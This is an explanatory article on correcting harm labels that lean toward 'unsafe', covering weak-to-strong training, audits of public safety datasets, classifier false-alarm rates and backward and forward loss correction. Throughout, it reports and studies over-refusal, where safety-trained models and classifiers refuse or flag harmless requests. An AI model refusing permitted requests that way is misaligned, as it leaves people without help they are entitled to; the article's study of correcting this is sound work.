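# Correcting harm labels that lean toward "unsafe": noise-corrected losses and small trusted sets

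## Over-cautious harm labels and the noise model that describes them

A harm label is a binary mark, "safe" or "unsafe", on a request to a language model or on the model's response. Developers use harm labels to train safety classifiers, which filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and to teach chatbots when to answer and when to decline. Training takes thousands of labels or more, and careful human judgment on each one is expensive, so many labels come from a cheaper source, such as a small model, a set of written rules, or annotators working from a short guideline. Any such source is called a weak labeler, and the more capable model that learns from it is called the strong student.

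A weak labeler can mistakenly mark an acceptable request unsafe (a false alarm) or a harmful one safe (a miss). Labels with far more false alarms than misses are conservatively biased, and a model trained on them tends to refuse requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. Methods from research on label noise, the study of training on partly wrong labels, can correct for this bias by estimating how often the labeler makes each kind of error and adjusting the training loss (the penalty that training minimizes) to compensate. These methods rely on a small probability model.

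### How a weak labeler teaches a stronger student

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on the labels of small ones. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, which made it the weak labeler. They ran it on fresh examples and kept its predictions as weak labels, then fine-tuned a much larger model on those. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. Their yardstick is the share of the distance between labeler and ceiling that the student covers, the "performance gap recovered":

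PGR = (student − weak labeler) / (ceiling − weak labeler)

On language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level labeler typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already has a good representation of the task from pretraining, so the labels only need to elicit it. They also raise the possibility that the student instead learns to imitate the labeler, including its errors, which is the main risk when the labels are over-cautious.

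Their tasks were general language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, ran the same procedure on harm labels, with 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. GPT-2 small supplied the labels and GPT-2 medium learned from them. The labeler scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so the student recovered only 18% of the gap. The result provides little evidence about over-caution, because the safe prompts came from asking ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts", which is unlikely to yield many that look alarming, and because a single score combines false alarms with misses. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a related set-up in which a weak model teaches a stronger one which of two responses is harmless.

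Weak labels matter for the noise model because they sometimes differ from the ones a careful check would give, but the models that produce them need not be small. For the safety classifiers in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), several large Qwen models voted on the labels, with a small hand-labeled set as a reference. The classifiers trained on those labels were much smaller than the voters.

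### Why the labels lean toward "unsafe"

Vague instructions are one cause of over-cautious labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report from their work at OpenAI that annotators with underspecified guidelines fall back on personal biases, and that the resulting model may become overly cautious. Written policy can also make labels stricter. According to the Qwen Team, some safety datasets follow a "prevent-at-source" approach, which filters out risky-looking prompts even if the answer would have been harmless, while others let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer them well. The team's own classifier has a middle category, "controversial", and a strict mode that counts that category as unsafe. Whether a strict label is an error depends on which policy defines the correct label, so error rates can only be measured once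 that policy is fixed.

A second cause is that the two errors rarely cost the labeler the same. Suppose a labeler thinks a request has probability p of being unsafe. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

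If missing a harmful request is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the cutoff is a 0.1 probability of harm, and the labeler will flag a request that has an 89% chance of being fine. This rule is fine for a filter, but it causes problems when the flag enters a training set only as "unsafe", because the student model then learns that the request is in fact harmful.

Labeling rules can have a cautious threshold built in. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labeler that applies eight hand-written rules to attributes that a language model assigns. The rules justify refusing any request for a method or steps on a sensitive topic, even if the request has an educational or fictional framing. Chemistry counts as a sensitive topic, so the labeler could easily favor refusing a question about how to store cleaning products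 safely. After training on 465 preference pairs from this labeler, a model refused 40.82% of 1,319 benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones, though it may have refused some of them without the new labels.

A labeler's lack of ability also seems to contribute to over-caution. Mu and colleagues trained models with a reward that depends on a second model, the grader, which judges simple statements about each response, such as whether it contains a refusal. As the grader got larger, the trained model over-refused less and stayed about as safe. With small graders, the training mostly encouraged refusing. The grader's judgments are not quite harm labels, so this is suggestive evidence for the link between a weak labeler and an over-cautious student, though it does come from safety training rather than an image or sentiment task.

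### Two error rates and a noise matrix

Every example x has a true label, which a careful check against the agreed policy would give, and an observed label, which the weak labeler gave. The false-alarm rate ρ_s is the probability that the labeler marks a truly safe example "unsafe". The miss rate ρ_u is the probability that it marks a truly unsafe example "safe". The subscript names the true class. Conservatively biased labels have ρ_s well above ρ_u.

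The noise matrix T holds the same information in a table whose rows are the true classes, and each row sums to one. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) uses this convention for any number of classes.

| | Observed "safe" | Observed "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 1 − ρ_s | ρ_s |
| Truly unsafe | ρ_u | 1 − ρ_u |

Using a single matrix for the whole dataset makes the strong assumption that every safe request is equally likely to be labeled unsafe, whether it asks for a pancake recipe or the plot of a murder mystery, and that every unsafe request is equally likely to be labeled safe. This is called class-conditional noise. It extends an older model by Angluin and Laird (1988), in which every label flips with the same probability. Two lines of work from 2013 set out the version with unequal rates. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan,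 Dhillon and colleagues, shows how to correct a loss when the rates are known. Scott, Blanchard and Handy studied when the noisy data alone determine the rates, a question that Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) treat at greater length in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*.

One identity follows from the class-conditional assumption, and the corrections all build on it. Take a request x, and let P(truly unsafe | x) be the chance that its true label is "unsafe". This chance can lie strictly between zero and one, because the same words may be harmful from one sender and harmless from another. An "unsafe" label can arise in two ways. Either the request is truly unsafe and the labeler catches it, or it is safe and the labeler raises a false alarm:

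P(labeled unsafe | x) = (1 − ρ_u) · P(truly unsafe | x) + ρ_s · P(truly safe | x)

The assumption enters here, since neither ρ_u nor ρ_s depends on x. Replacing P(truly safe | x) with 1 − P(truly unsafe | x) and collecting terms gives

**P(labeled unsafe | x) = ρ_s + (1 − ρ_s − ρ_u) · P(truly unsafe | x)**

So the noisy probability is a linear function of the clean one. It rises from ρ_s for a request that is certainly safe to 1 − ρ_u for one that is certainly unsafe. If both rates are known, we can recover the clean probability by subtracting ρ_s from the noisy probability and dividing the result by 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u.

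The slope, 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u, has to be positive. If it were zero, every request would have the same chance ρ_s of an "unsafe" label, and the labels would carry no information about harm. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) give this reason in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* for requiring that the two rates sum to less than one. If the slope were negative, truly unsafe requests would be labeled "unsafe" less often than safe ones. The data alone could not reveal this reversal, because the same observations would fit equally well if "safe" and "unsafe" were swapped. Requiring a positive slope rules it out. This condition is mild, since one rate can be close to one if the other is small enough. A positive slope also keeps requests in the right order, because a request that is more likely to be truly unsafe is also more likely to get an "unsafe" label.

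### A running example: 10,000 requests

In this invented example, a weak labeler marks 10,000 requests, of which 8,000 are truly safe and 2,000 are unsafe. Its false-alarm rate is 0.30 and its miss rate is 0.02.

| | Observed "safe" | Observed "unsafe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 5,600 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Truly unsafe | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Total | 5,640 | 4,360 | 10,000 |

The identity gives the same total. On average a request has a 0.2 chance of being truly unsafe, and 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.436.

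Of the 4,360 requests labeled "unsafe", 2,400 (55%) are safe. Of the 5,640 labeled "safe", 40 (0.7%) are unsafe. This labeler's "unsafe" labels are therefore wrong more often than right, while its "safe" labels are nearly always right. Blanchard and colleagues describe noise using these shares, which measure how much each observed class is contaminated by the other, and Bayes' rule links them to ρ_s and ρ_u. The two descriptions are easy to confuse, but the shares depend on how common unsafe requests are. The same labeler would therefore produce different shares on traffic with a different proportion of unsafe requests, whereas ρ_s and ρ_u would stay the same under the class-conditional model.

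### From biased labels to over-refusal

With enough data and capacity, a strong student trained on the 10,000 uncorrected labels learns P(labeled unsafe | x) and flags a request when that probability exceeds 0.5. By the identity, the noisy probability reaches 0.5 when the clean one reaches (0.5 − 0.30) / 0.68, or about 0.29. The student's effective cutoff on the clean probability therefore drops from 0.50 to about 0.29, and it refuses every request in between. Natarajan and colleagues prove the general form of this shift, which applies to harm labels only as far as the class-conditional assumption does.

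At a 30% false-alarm rate, the shift changes an ideal student's decisions only on doubtful requests. A request that is certainly safe has a 0.30 probability of being labeled unsafe, which is still below one half, so the student lets it through. Once ρ_s passes 0.5, the student flags everything.

Real labelers do not spread their false alarms so evenly, so the example has a hidden structure. Of the 8,000 safe requests, 3,000 are borderline, and many of these are harmless in substance but alarming in wording or subject. The labeler flags 2,300 of the borderline requests (77%) and 100 of the other 5,000 (2%). The total is 2,400 of 8,000, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 0.30.

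Noise is instance-dependent when the probability of an error varies between examples of the same class. Menon and colleagues write the two rates as functions of x, and the identity then holds for each request, with that request's own rates in place of the shared ones. They also define a special case in which the noise is highest where the true class is most uncertain. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, where people make more mistakes on hard cases. Burns and colleagues say that the errors in their weak labels are instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Patrini and colleagues call the class-conditional model an approximation of real corruption that is still useful in some settings.

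The difference is large for the student. If it can recognize borderline requests but cannot distinguish the ones the labeler flagged from the rest, it learns to refuse all 3,000, because 77% of them are labeled "unsafe". That includes the 700 that the labeler marked safe. The student's false-alarm rate is then at least 37.5%, higher than the labeler's 30%.

Over-refusal can also appear when the labels are right. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that models trained on pairs of a toxic prompt and a safe refusal came to reject more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The paper attributes these refusals to spillover, in which an update that makes the model more likely to refuse a toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it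 represents in a similar way.

Gaps in the data can do even more damage. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model with human safety data, it refused every acceptable prompt in their evaluation. Safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, but just a third of the acceptable requests had a low-ranked refusal as an example, so the reward model hardly learned that refusing could be wrong. After they added the missing refusals and retrained, the new model still answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests in human evaluation, compared with 98.1% for a model trained without safety data. The annotators had been labeling similar prompts for months under detailed guidelines. A noise matrix T has no entry for missing examples or spillover, so a correction built on T fixes neither.

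### The trusted set

The 10,000 observed labels don't show which of them are wrong. The usual way to find out is to use a trusted set (also called gold data), a small number of examples with verified labels. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, describe how to estimate T from such a set. They run the cheap labeling process on the trusted examples as well, so that each has both a true and an observed label, and count how often each true label receives each observed label. Their data were clothing images, handwritten digits and names in Estonian text, but the counting works the same way for harm labels. A trusted set can also serve as training data. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that on general language tasks with mid-sized budgets, a mix of many cheap labels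 and a few good ones worked better than either kind alone.

Among 100 safe requests drawn at random from the example, about 30 would carry a false "unsafe" label, which gives a fair estimate of ρ_s. If the checkers also note which requests are borderline, they will find about 29 of those false alarms among some 38 borderline requests, and only about one among the remaining 62.

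## Measured errors in real harm labels

The invented labeler in the running example marks 30% of safe requests as unsafe and misses 2% of unsafe ones. Real harm labels are seldom so one-sided. Audits of public datasets have found many errors in both directions, and some widely used labels lean toward "safe". The best evidence of over-caution comes from tests of safety classifiers on harmless requests that sound alarming. The measurements below all concern harm labels, but some of those labels are for online comments or chatbot responses rather than requests.

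### An audit of eleven datasets

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for label errors in 11 datasets from five public sources. Seven come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that annotators rated for toxicity, threats, insults and four other qualities. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain prompts with chatbot responses, each marked safe or unsafe. The other two datasets, Harmless and Red-Team, come from Anthropic. Harmless contains pairs of conversations, and annotators picked the less harmful one in each pair. Red-Team contains conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, each with a harmfulness score.

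The audit's algorithm compares each label with the labels of similar texts and flags the ones that fit worst. On average it flagged 6.16% of labels, ranging from 2.22% (obscenity in Civil Comments) to 15.11% (Harmless). The same comparison estimates the noise matrix without verified labels. For three of the datasets, a human annotator also checked about 200 examples.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Estimated ρ_s | Estimated ρ_u | Wrong in the hand check |
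|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 4.8% | 29.7% | 22.7% | 9.0% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 15.4% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| Red-Team | 12.4% | 17.4% | 18.7% | – |
| Harmless | 15.1% | 49.8% | 50.2% | – |

The 6.16% is the share of suspicious labels, and a larger human check on Civil Comments suggests that it's a poor guide to the share that are wrong. Annotators re-read 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not, and found 415 errors among the flagged comments and 189 among the rest. Zhu and colleagues report this as a hit rate of 69%, because 415 of the 604 errors were in the flagged group. But the sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments, while in the full dataset the algorithm left about 95% of the toxicity labels unflagged. If 18.9% of those are wrong, these errors make up 18% of all labels,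 and the confirmed errors among flagged labels add another 2%. On these figures, about a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the algorithm flagged only a tenth of the errors.

In the smaller check, the error rate for the same labels was 9%, less than half the earlier figure. Its annotator had read ChatGPT's explanations before deciding, which may have made the verdicts agree more often. An error rate of around 10% seems reasonable for BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, since the hand checks and the estimated matrices roughly agree.

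### Which way the errors run

For BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, the estimated false-alarm rates are 4 and 2 percentage points higher than the miss rates, so the labels lean only mildly toward "unsafe", far less than in the running example.

The estimates for Civil Comments look more lopsided, with false-alarm rates of 27% to 37% across the seven qualities, but they can't describe the full dataset. Under the class-conditional model, the share of examples labeled "unsafe" equals ρ_s plus a nonnegative term, so it can't be lower than ρ_s. But only about 14% of the comments are labeled "toxic", well below the estimated ρ_s of 29.7%. Either the estimate came from a rebalanced sample or one of its assumptions fails.

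The human check instead suggests that the labels lean toward "non-toxic". Of the 1,000 flagged comments, 903 had a "non-toxic" label, and annotators agreed that 342 of these were toxic. The other 97 had a "toxic" label, and annotators judged 73 of them harmless. If we scale these counts up to the full dataset and ignore errors the algorithm did not flag, the miss rate is about 11% and the false-alarm rate about 0.4%. The unflagged errors could change both figures a great deal, since Zhu and colleagues don't break down the 189 errors in the unflagged group by direction. Still, there is no good evidence here that the toxicity labels lean toward "toxic".

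Some of the errors come from how the datasets were assembled. To build the Red-Team dataset, Zhu and colleagues split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. As a result, an exchange in which the user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help got the label "harmful", even though nobody had judged it harmful on its own.

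These errors affect training, but by varying amounts. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, on the original labels and on the algorithm's corrected ones. They tested both versions on examples where the two sets of labels agreed. On BeaverTails, correction raised BERT's accuracy only from 91.6% to 92.1%. On severe toxicity, which is rare, it raised BERT's F1 score (which combines precision with the share of toxic comments caught) from 8 to 27.

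### Why "safer of two" does not mean "safe"

In the Harmless row of the audit table, the two estimated rates add up to one, so the slope 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u is zero and the labels carry no information about harm. The annotators had compared pairs of conversations, not guessed, and the audit labeled the one they preferred in each pair "harmless" and the other "harmful".

A comparison shows which of two responses is more harmful, not whether either one is harmful. One response in each pair is labeled "safe" and the other "unsafe", so a pair of harmful responses produces a miss and a pair of harmless ones produces a false alarm. Even a perfect annotator would produce these errors, and their rate depends on how the pairs were chosen. Zhu and colleagues give this as the main reason for the poor result on Harmless. When they kept the pairs intact and looked only for wrong comparisons, their algorithm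 flagged 5.4% of pairs, about a third of the earlier share.

An audit of the same Anthropic data shows how common such pairs are. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, hand-labeled about 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had chosen as more harmless. Only 11.8% were what one would want from a safety dataset, with the assistant refusing for safety reasons or explaining why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

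Treating every preferred conversation as "safe" would therefore make 43.7% of the "safe" labels wrong. The miss rate, which is the share of harmful conversations labeled "safe", also depends on how many of the rejected conversations are harmful. If the annotators ordered the pairs correctly, between 43.7% and 100% of the rejected conversations are harmful, which puts the miss rate between 30% and 50%.

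Both shares are available for two datasets. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's combined helpful and harmless data. They wanted pairs with a safe "chosen" response and an unsafe "rejected" one, since their training method learns to prefer the first over the second. Only 11.8% of the pairs qualified. The last two columns below show the error rates if we treat "chosen" as "safe", "rejected" as "unsafe", and the judge's verdicts as true.

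| Dataset | "Chosen" but unsafe | "Rejected" but safe | Implied ρ_s | Implied ρ_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82.2% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 45.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 6.6% | 87.2% | 48.3% | 34.0% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, 100 pairs contain on average 82.2 unsafe chosen responses and 97.9 unsafe rejected ones. The labels miss the unsafe chosen responses, which make up 45.6% of all unsafe responses (82.2 / 180.1). These labels lean heavily toward "safe", the opposite of over-caution. A student trained on them would learn that many harmful responses are acceptable.

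SafeRLHF also has a separate safety label for each response. The Zhu audit used these labels, and their estimated miss rate was only 10.7%. Anyone building harm labels from this dataset would do well to use them rather than the preferences.

The labels in HH-RLHF fail for a different reason. Kumar and colleagues point out that "rejected" there often means less helpful. In one of their examples, the user asks for a senator's home address, and the rejected response declines to give it. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, about 73% of the dataset comes from its helpful portion, which includes conversations about subjects like cooking and holidays. This helps explain why most rejected responses are safe, and why only 6.6% of the chosen responses were unsafe, compared with 43.7% in the hand-labeled sample from the harmless portion.

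Kumar and colleagues' counts suggest that few pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are truly inverted, although they describe its labels as "effectively inverted". A truly inverted pair has two faults, an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. One fault appears in 82.2% of pairs and the other in 2.1%, which adds up to 84.3%. Only 84.0% of pairs failed the filter by having at least one fault, so about 0.3% have both. The same calculation gives just under 2% for HH-RLHF. In nearly all the pairs that failed, both responses are safe or both are unsafe, and the annotators mostly got the order right.

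### Safety classifiers and judges

Developers now often label data with a safety classifier or a general language model, so the error rates of these systems matter most for new datasets. A few recent evaluations show whether these systems more often mislabel safe content as unsafe or unsafe content as safe.

Kumar and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against 200 responses that they had labeled by hand without seeing its verdicts. The judge labeled 13 of the 112 unsafe responses safe and one of the 88 safe responses unsafe. Because its errors lean toward "safe", the 82.2% above may, if anything, be too low. The 11.6% miss rate depends on the sample, half of which came from responses that the judge had called unsafe. If each kind of verdict were wrong as often as in this sample, the miss rate would be about 34% in a pool where the judge calls 80% of responses safe.

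*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 safety classifiers on requests, on the reasoning that models write before they answer, and on final answers. One of the more balanced classifiers, PolyGuard-8B, had a false-alarm rate of 9.11% and a miss rate of 9.58% on requests. Its F1 score was only 15% on reasoning and 30% on final answers, so error rates measured on requests can't be assumed to hold for labels on responses.

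Other test sets contain only harmless requests that look harmful, so the only possible error is a false alarm. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran 13 classifiers on one such set, PHTest, which includes the prompt "how to kill a mosquito". The false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 72%, with a median of about 20%. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, used XSTest, whose benign prompts include words such as "kill" in harmless contexts, for example a question about ending a computer process. Their classifier, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of the benign prompts.

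| Labeler | Examples | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | General requests (TRACE) | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chatbot responses | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Arbiter | Borderline requests (XSTest) | 4.8% | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | Borderline requests (PHTest) | 6.8% | – |
| LLaDA-Guard | Borderline requests (PHTest) | 12.1% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Borderline requests (PHTest) | 19.8% | – |
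| WildGuard | Borderline requests (PHTest) | 23.0% | – |
| Granite Guardian 2B | Borderline requests (PHTest) | 72.1% | – |

Typical false-alarm rates on borderline requests are thus about twice PolyGuard's rate on general ones. The comparison is rough because these evaluations don't report both rates for any single classifier. The TRACE requests also don't represent everyday traffic, where most requests are probably much easier to recognize as safe.

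A test that keeps the classifier the same and changes the requests gives better evidence that ρ_s varies within the safe class. Lek and colleagues used harmless prompts with increasing numbers of words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian flagged more prompts as the number of these words rose. All of the prompts were safe, so the flag rate would have stayed flat under class-conditional noise.

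A second experiment suggests why this happens. Lek and colleagues showed the classifiers each prompt a tenth at a time and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. For most classifiers, this probability often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even when the rest of the prompt made it harmless. The probability changed more smoothly for their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the text fits each label, so every word affects the result.

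Smaller classifiers also tend to raise more false alarms on borderline requests. In the Qwen3Guard family, the false alarm rate on PHTest falls from 32% to 24% to 20% as the model grows from 0.6 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. Granite Guardian's rate drops from 72% at 2 billion to 27% at 5 billion. This fits the idea that weak labelers are over-cautious partly because they can't tell alarming wording from harmful content. The ShieldGemma family is an exception, since its smallest model flagged only 2.5% of the prompts.

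A labeler can also have a low false-alarm rate because it flags very little. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2% of PHTest, but its average F1 score on six test sets that mix safe and unsafe examples was 36, against 85 for the best classifier. It probably missed most of the unsafe examples. But a classifier can have few false alarms without missing many unsafe examples. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a classifier distilled from Arbiter missed 3.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Arbiter's miss rate was only slightly higher.

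The bias can change direction from one test set to the next. In *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses, the reverse of what the PHTest and F1 results suggest. The two evaluations may have used different cutoffs or definitions of harm. A developer who takes a labeler's error rates from a published benchmark could therefore correct in the wrong direction, so it would be safer to measure them on the data to be labeled.

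The invented labeler in the running example flags 77% of borderline requests. Among the classifiers above, only the smallest Granite model comes close to that rate, and most of the better ones flag between 5% and 25%. But real classifiers' error rates also differ between borderline and other requests, so a correction with a single ρ_s will correct too little on borderline requests and too much on the rest.

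### Error, disagreement and policy

Some of the errors that the human checkers found may be disagreements between readers rather than mistakes. In Civil Comments, each comment's score is the share of annotators who called it toxic, and its label depends on the threshold applied to that score. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 30% for toxicity and 10% for threats. A comment that 40% of annotators found toxic therefore counts as toxic, although a single new reader would probably disagree. With a 50% threshold, it would count as harmless.

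Anthropic deliberately gave its annotators no definition of harm, because it wanted a diverse dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some annotators tried to provoke harmful answers with questions about violent crime, while others asked what one would write with alphabet soup. If two people mean different things by "harmful", comparing their labels won't show which of them made a mistake.

Auditors' suggested corrections also involve a view about policy. In BeaverTails, the audit's algorithm changed an explanation of how to siphon gas from "unsafe" to "safe", and a description of lock-picking tools from "safe" to "unsafe". Both answers are easy to find elsewhere, and both could help a thief. A policy could reasonably allow both or forbid both, but it's hard to think of one that would allow the siphoning answer and forbid the lock-picking one.

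Language models also disagree with each other, even when given the same instructions. On the 200 hand-labeled responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 91% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model than Haiku, agreed only 82% of the time. Kumar and colleagues don't say whether Sonnet's disagreements leaned toward "safe" or "unsafe". Sonnet may have made more mistakes or read the rubric differently from the two people who set the reference labels.

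Since the agreed policy defines the true labels, changing the policy changes the error rates. Suppose that in the running example the labeler's output stays the same, but a stricter policy counts 1,000 of the 2,300 flagged borderline requests as unsafe. There are now 7,000 safe requests with 1,400 false alarms, and 3,000 unsafe requests with the same 40 misses. The false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 20%, and the miss rate from 2% to 1.3%.

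A trusted set therefore needs a written policy before anyone starts checking, and it should be the policy that the finished model will follow. Labels in ready-made borderline test sets reflect their makers' idea of what is harmless, which may not match that policy. Even with a clear policy, careful checkers will sometimes disagree. They can discuss each such case and settle on a label, as Kumar and colleagues did, or record the share who chose "unsafe" and treat it as an estimate of P(truly unsafe | x).

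## Backward and forward loss correction

Once a developer has measured the weak labeler's two error rates on the right data and under the right policy, the noise matrix T is known. Two standard methods then use T to change the loss, so that the developer can train on the biased labels without passing the bias to the student. Backward correction recombines the losses so that, averaged over the labeler's errors, they equal the losses that correct labels would have given. Forward correction applies the labeler's error rates to the student's predictions before comparing them with the labels.

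The worked examples below reuse the invented labeler, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.30 and a miss rate of 0.02, so its slope, 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u, is 0.68. All the derivations assume class-conditional noise.

### Backward correction

Classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy. If the student gives a request probability q of being unsafe, an "unsafe" label costs −ln q and a "safe" label costs −ln(1 − q). Call these costs loss(unsafe) and loss(safe). Ideally the student would pay loss(safe) on every truly safe request and loss(unsafe) on every truly unsafe one, but training only has the weak labels. Backward correction therefore replaces the two costs with new ones, C(safe) and C(unsafe), that come out right on average:

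0.70 · C(safe) + 0.30 · C(unsafe) = loss(safe)

0.02 · C(safe) + 0.98 · C(unsafe) = loss(unsafe)

The top line describes a truly safe request, which gets a "safe" label 70% of the time and an "unsafe" label 30% of the time. The bottom line does the same for a truly unsafe request. Solving the pair gives

C(safe) = [0.98 · loss(safe) − 0.30 · loss(unsafe)] / 0.68 ≈ **1.44 · loss(safe) − 0.44 · loss(unsafe)**

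C(unsafe) = [0.70 · loss(unsafe) − 0.02 · loss(safe)] / 0.68 ≈ **1.03 · loss(unsafe) − 0.03 · loss(safe)**

For other labelers, 0.98 becomes 1 − ρ_u, 0.70 becomes 1 − ρ_s, and the divisor becomes 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u. Natarajan and colleagues introduced this loss for two classes, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number. In their version, ℓ is the vector of ordinary losses, one for each possible label, and the corrected losses are T⁻¹ℓ. The proof that this works takes two lines:

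1. Given the true label, the expected corrected loss is the matching entry of T(T⁻¹ℓ), which is ℓ.
2. Averaging over the true labels then gives the expected loss on clean data.

The proof does not depend on the student's predictions, so the corrected loss on noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss for every student.

The correction barely changes the loss for an "unsafe" label, even though 55% of this labeler's "unsafe" labels are wrong, because it corrects for the errors on average without trying to find the wrong labels. A safe request wrongly labeled "unsafe" still gets close to the full loss(unsafe), and the −0.44 term in the loss for correctly labeled safe requests offsets this. For example, suppose the student gives a safe request a 0.2 probability of being unsafe. With a correct label, the loss would be 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.39 if the weak label is "safe" and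 1.65 if it is "unsafe", so the average is 0.70 × (−0.39) + 0.30 × 1.65, which is also 0.22.

### What the negative weights do to training

The corrected losses average 0.22, but this average is noisy because the individual values are −0.39 and 1.65. For any request, the two corrected losses differ by the gap between loss(unsafe) and loss(safe), divided by the slope. The variance therefore grows with the inverse square of the slope. A slope of 0.68 roughly doubles the variance, and a slope of 0.1 multiplies it by 100.

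The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound is proportional to (1 + |ρ_s − ρ_u|) / (1 − ρ_s − ρ_u), which is 1.88 for the running example. For simple models, this term shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of examples, so the same guarantee takes about 3.5 times as many weak labels as clean ones. If the false-alarm rate were 0.60, it would take about 17 times as many. These are worst-case bounds, and fewer weak labels may be enough in practice.

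A more serious problem is that the corrected loss has no lower bound. As q approaches zero on a request labeled "safe", loss(safe) vanishes, but loss(unsafe), which is subtracted, grows without limit. The corrected loss is about −2.0 at q = 0.01 and −4.1 at q = 0.0001. If the student sees many similar requests, the false alarms among them keep q from approaching zero. But a large network can learn each training request separately, and it can then lower its loss indefinitely by assigning ever higher probability to the labels it was given.

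The gradients show the same thing. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes q toward 0 for a "safe" label and toward 1 for an "unsafe" one, and the push fades as q gets close. Backward correction instead pushes q toward (0 − 0.30) / 0.68 = −0.44 for a "safe" label and (1 − 0.30) / 0.68 = 1.03 for an "unsafe" one. This is the formula that recovers a clean probability from a noisy one, applied to a single label. No probability can reach −0.44, so the push toward it never fades to zero.

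Backward correction causes fewer problems for small models. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected logistic loss stays convex in the student's score, so a linear model has no false minimum where training could get stuck. When the noise matrix T is hard to invert, Patrini and colleagues suggest first mixing it with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming less noise and accepting some bias.

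Backward correction is also useful for evaluation. On held-out requests, memorization can't lower the student's loss, so the corrected average is a fair estimate of the clean loss. With 2,000 held-out requests like the one above, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.02. A developer could use it to compare students without verified labels, as long as the error rates are right.

### Forward correction

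Forward correction leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. If a request has probability q of being truly unsafe, this labeler will mark it "unsafe" with probability 0.30 + 0.68q. The student still outputs q, but training compares the label with the converted probability:

- an "unsafe" label costs −ln(0.30 + 0.68q)
- a "safe" label costs −ln(0.70 − 0.68q)

After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses q itself. With more than two classes, the conversion multiplies the vector of predicted probabilities by the transpose of T.

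q ends up as the clean probability because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Given enough data and a flexible enough student, 0.30 + 0.68q therefore approaches the actual rate of "unsafe" labels for requests like x. That rate is 0.30 + 0.68 · P(truly unsafe | x), so q has to equal P(truly unsafe | x). Patrini and colleagues prove this for any proper loss and any invertible T.

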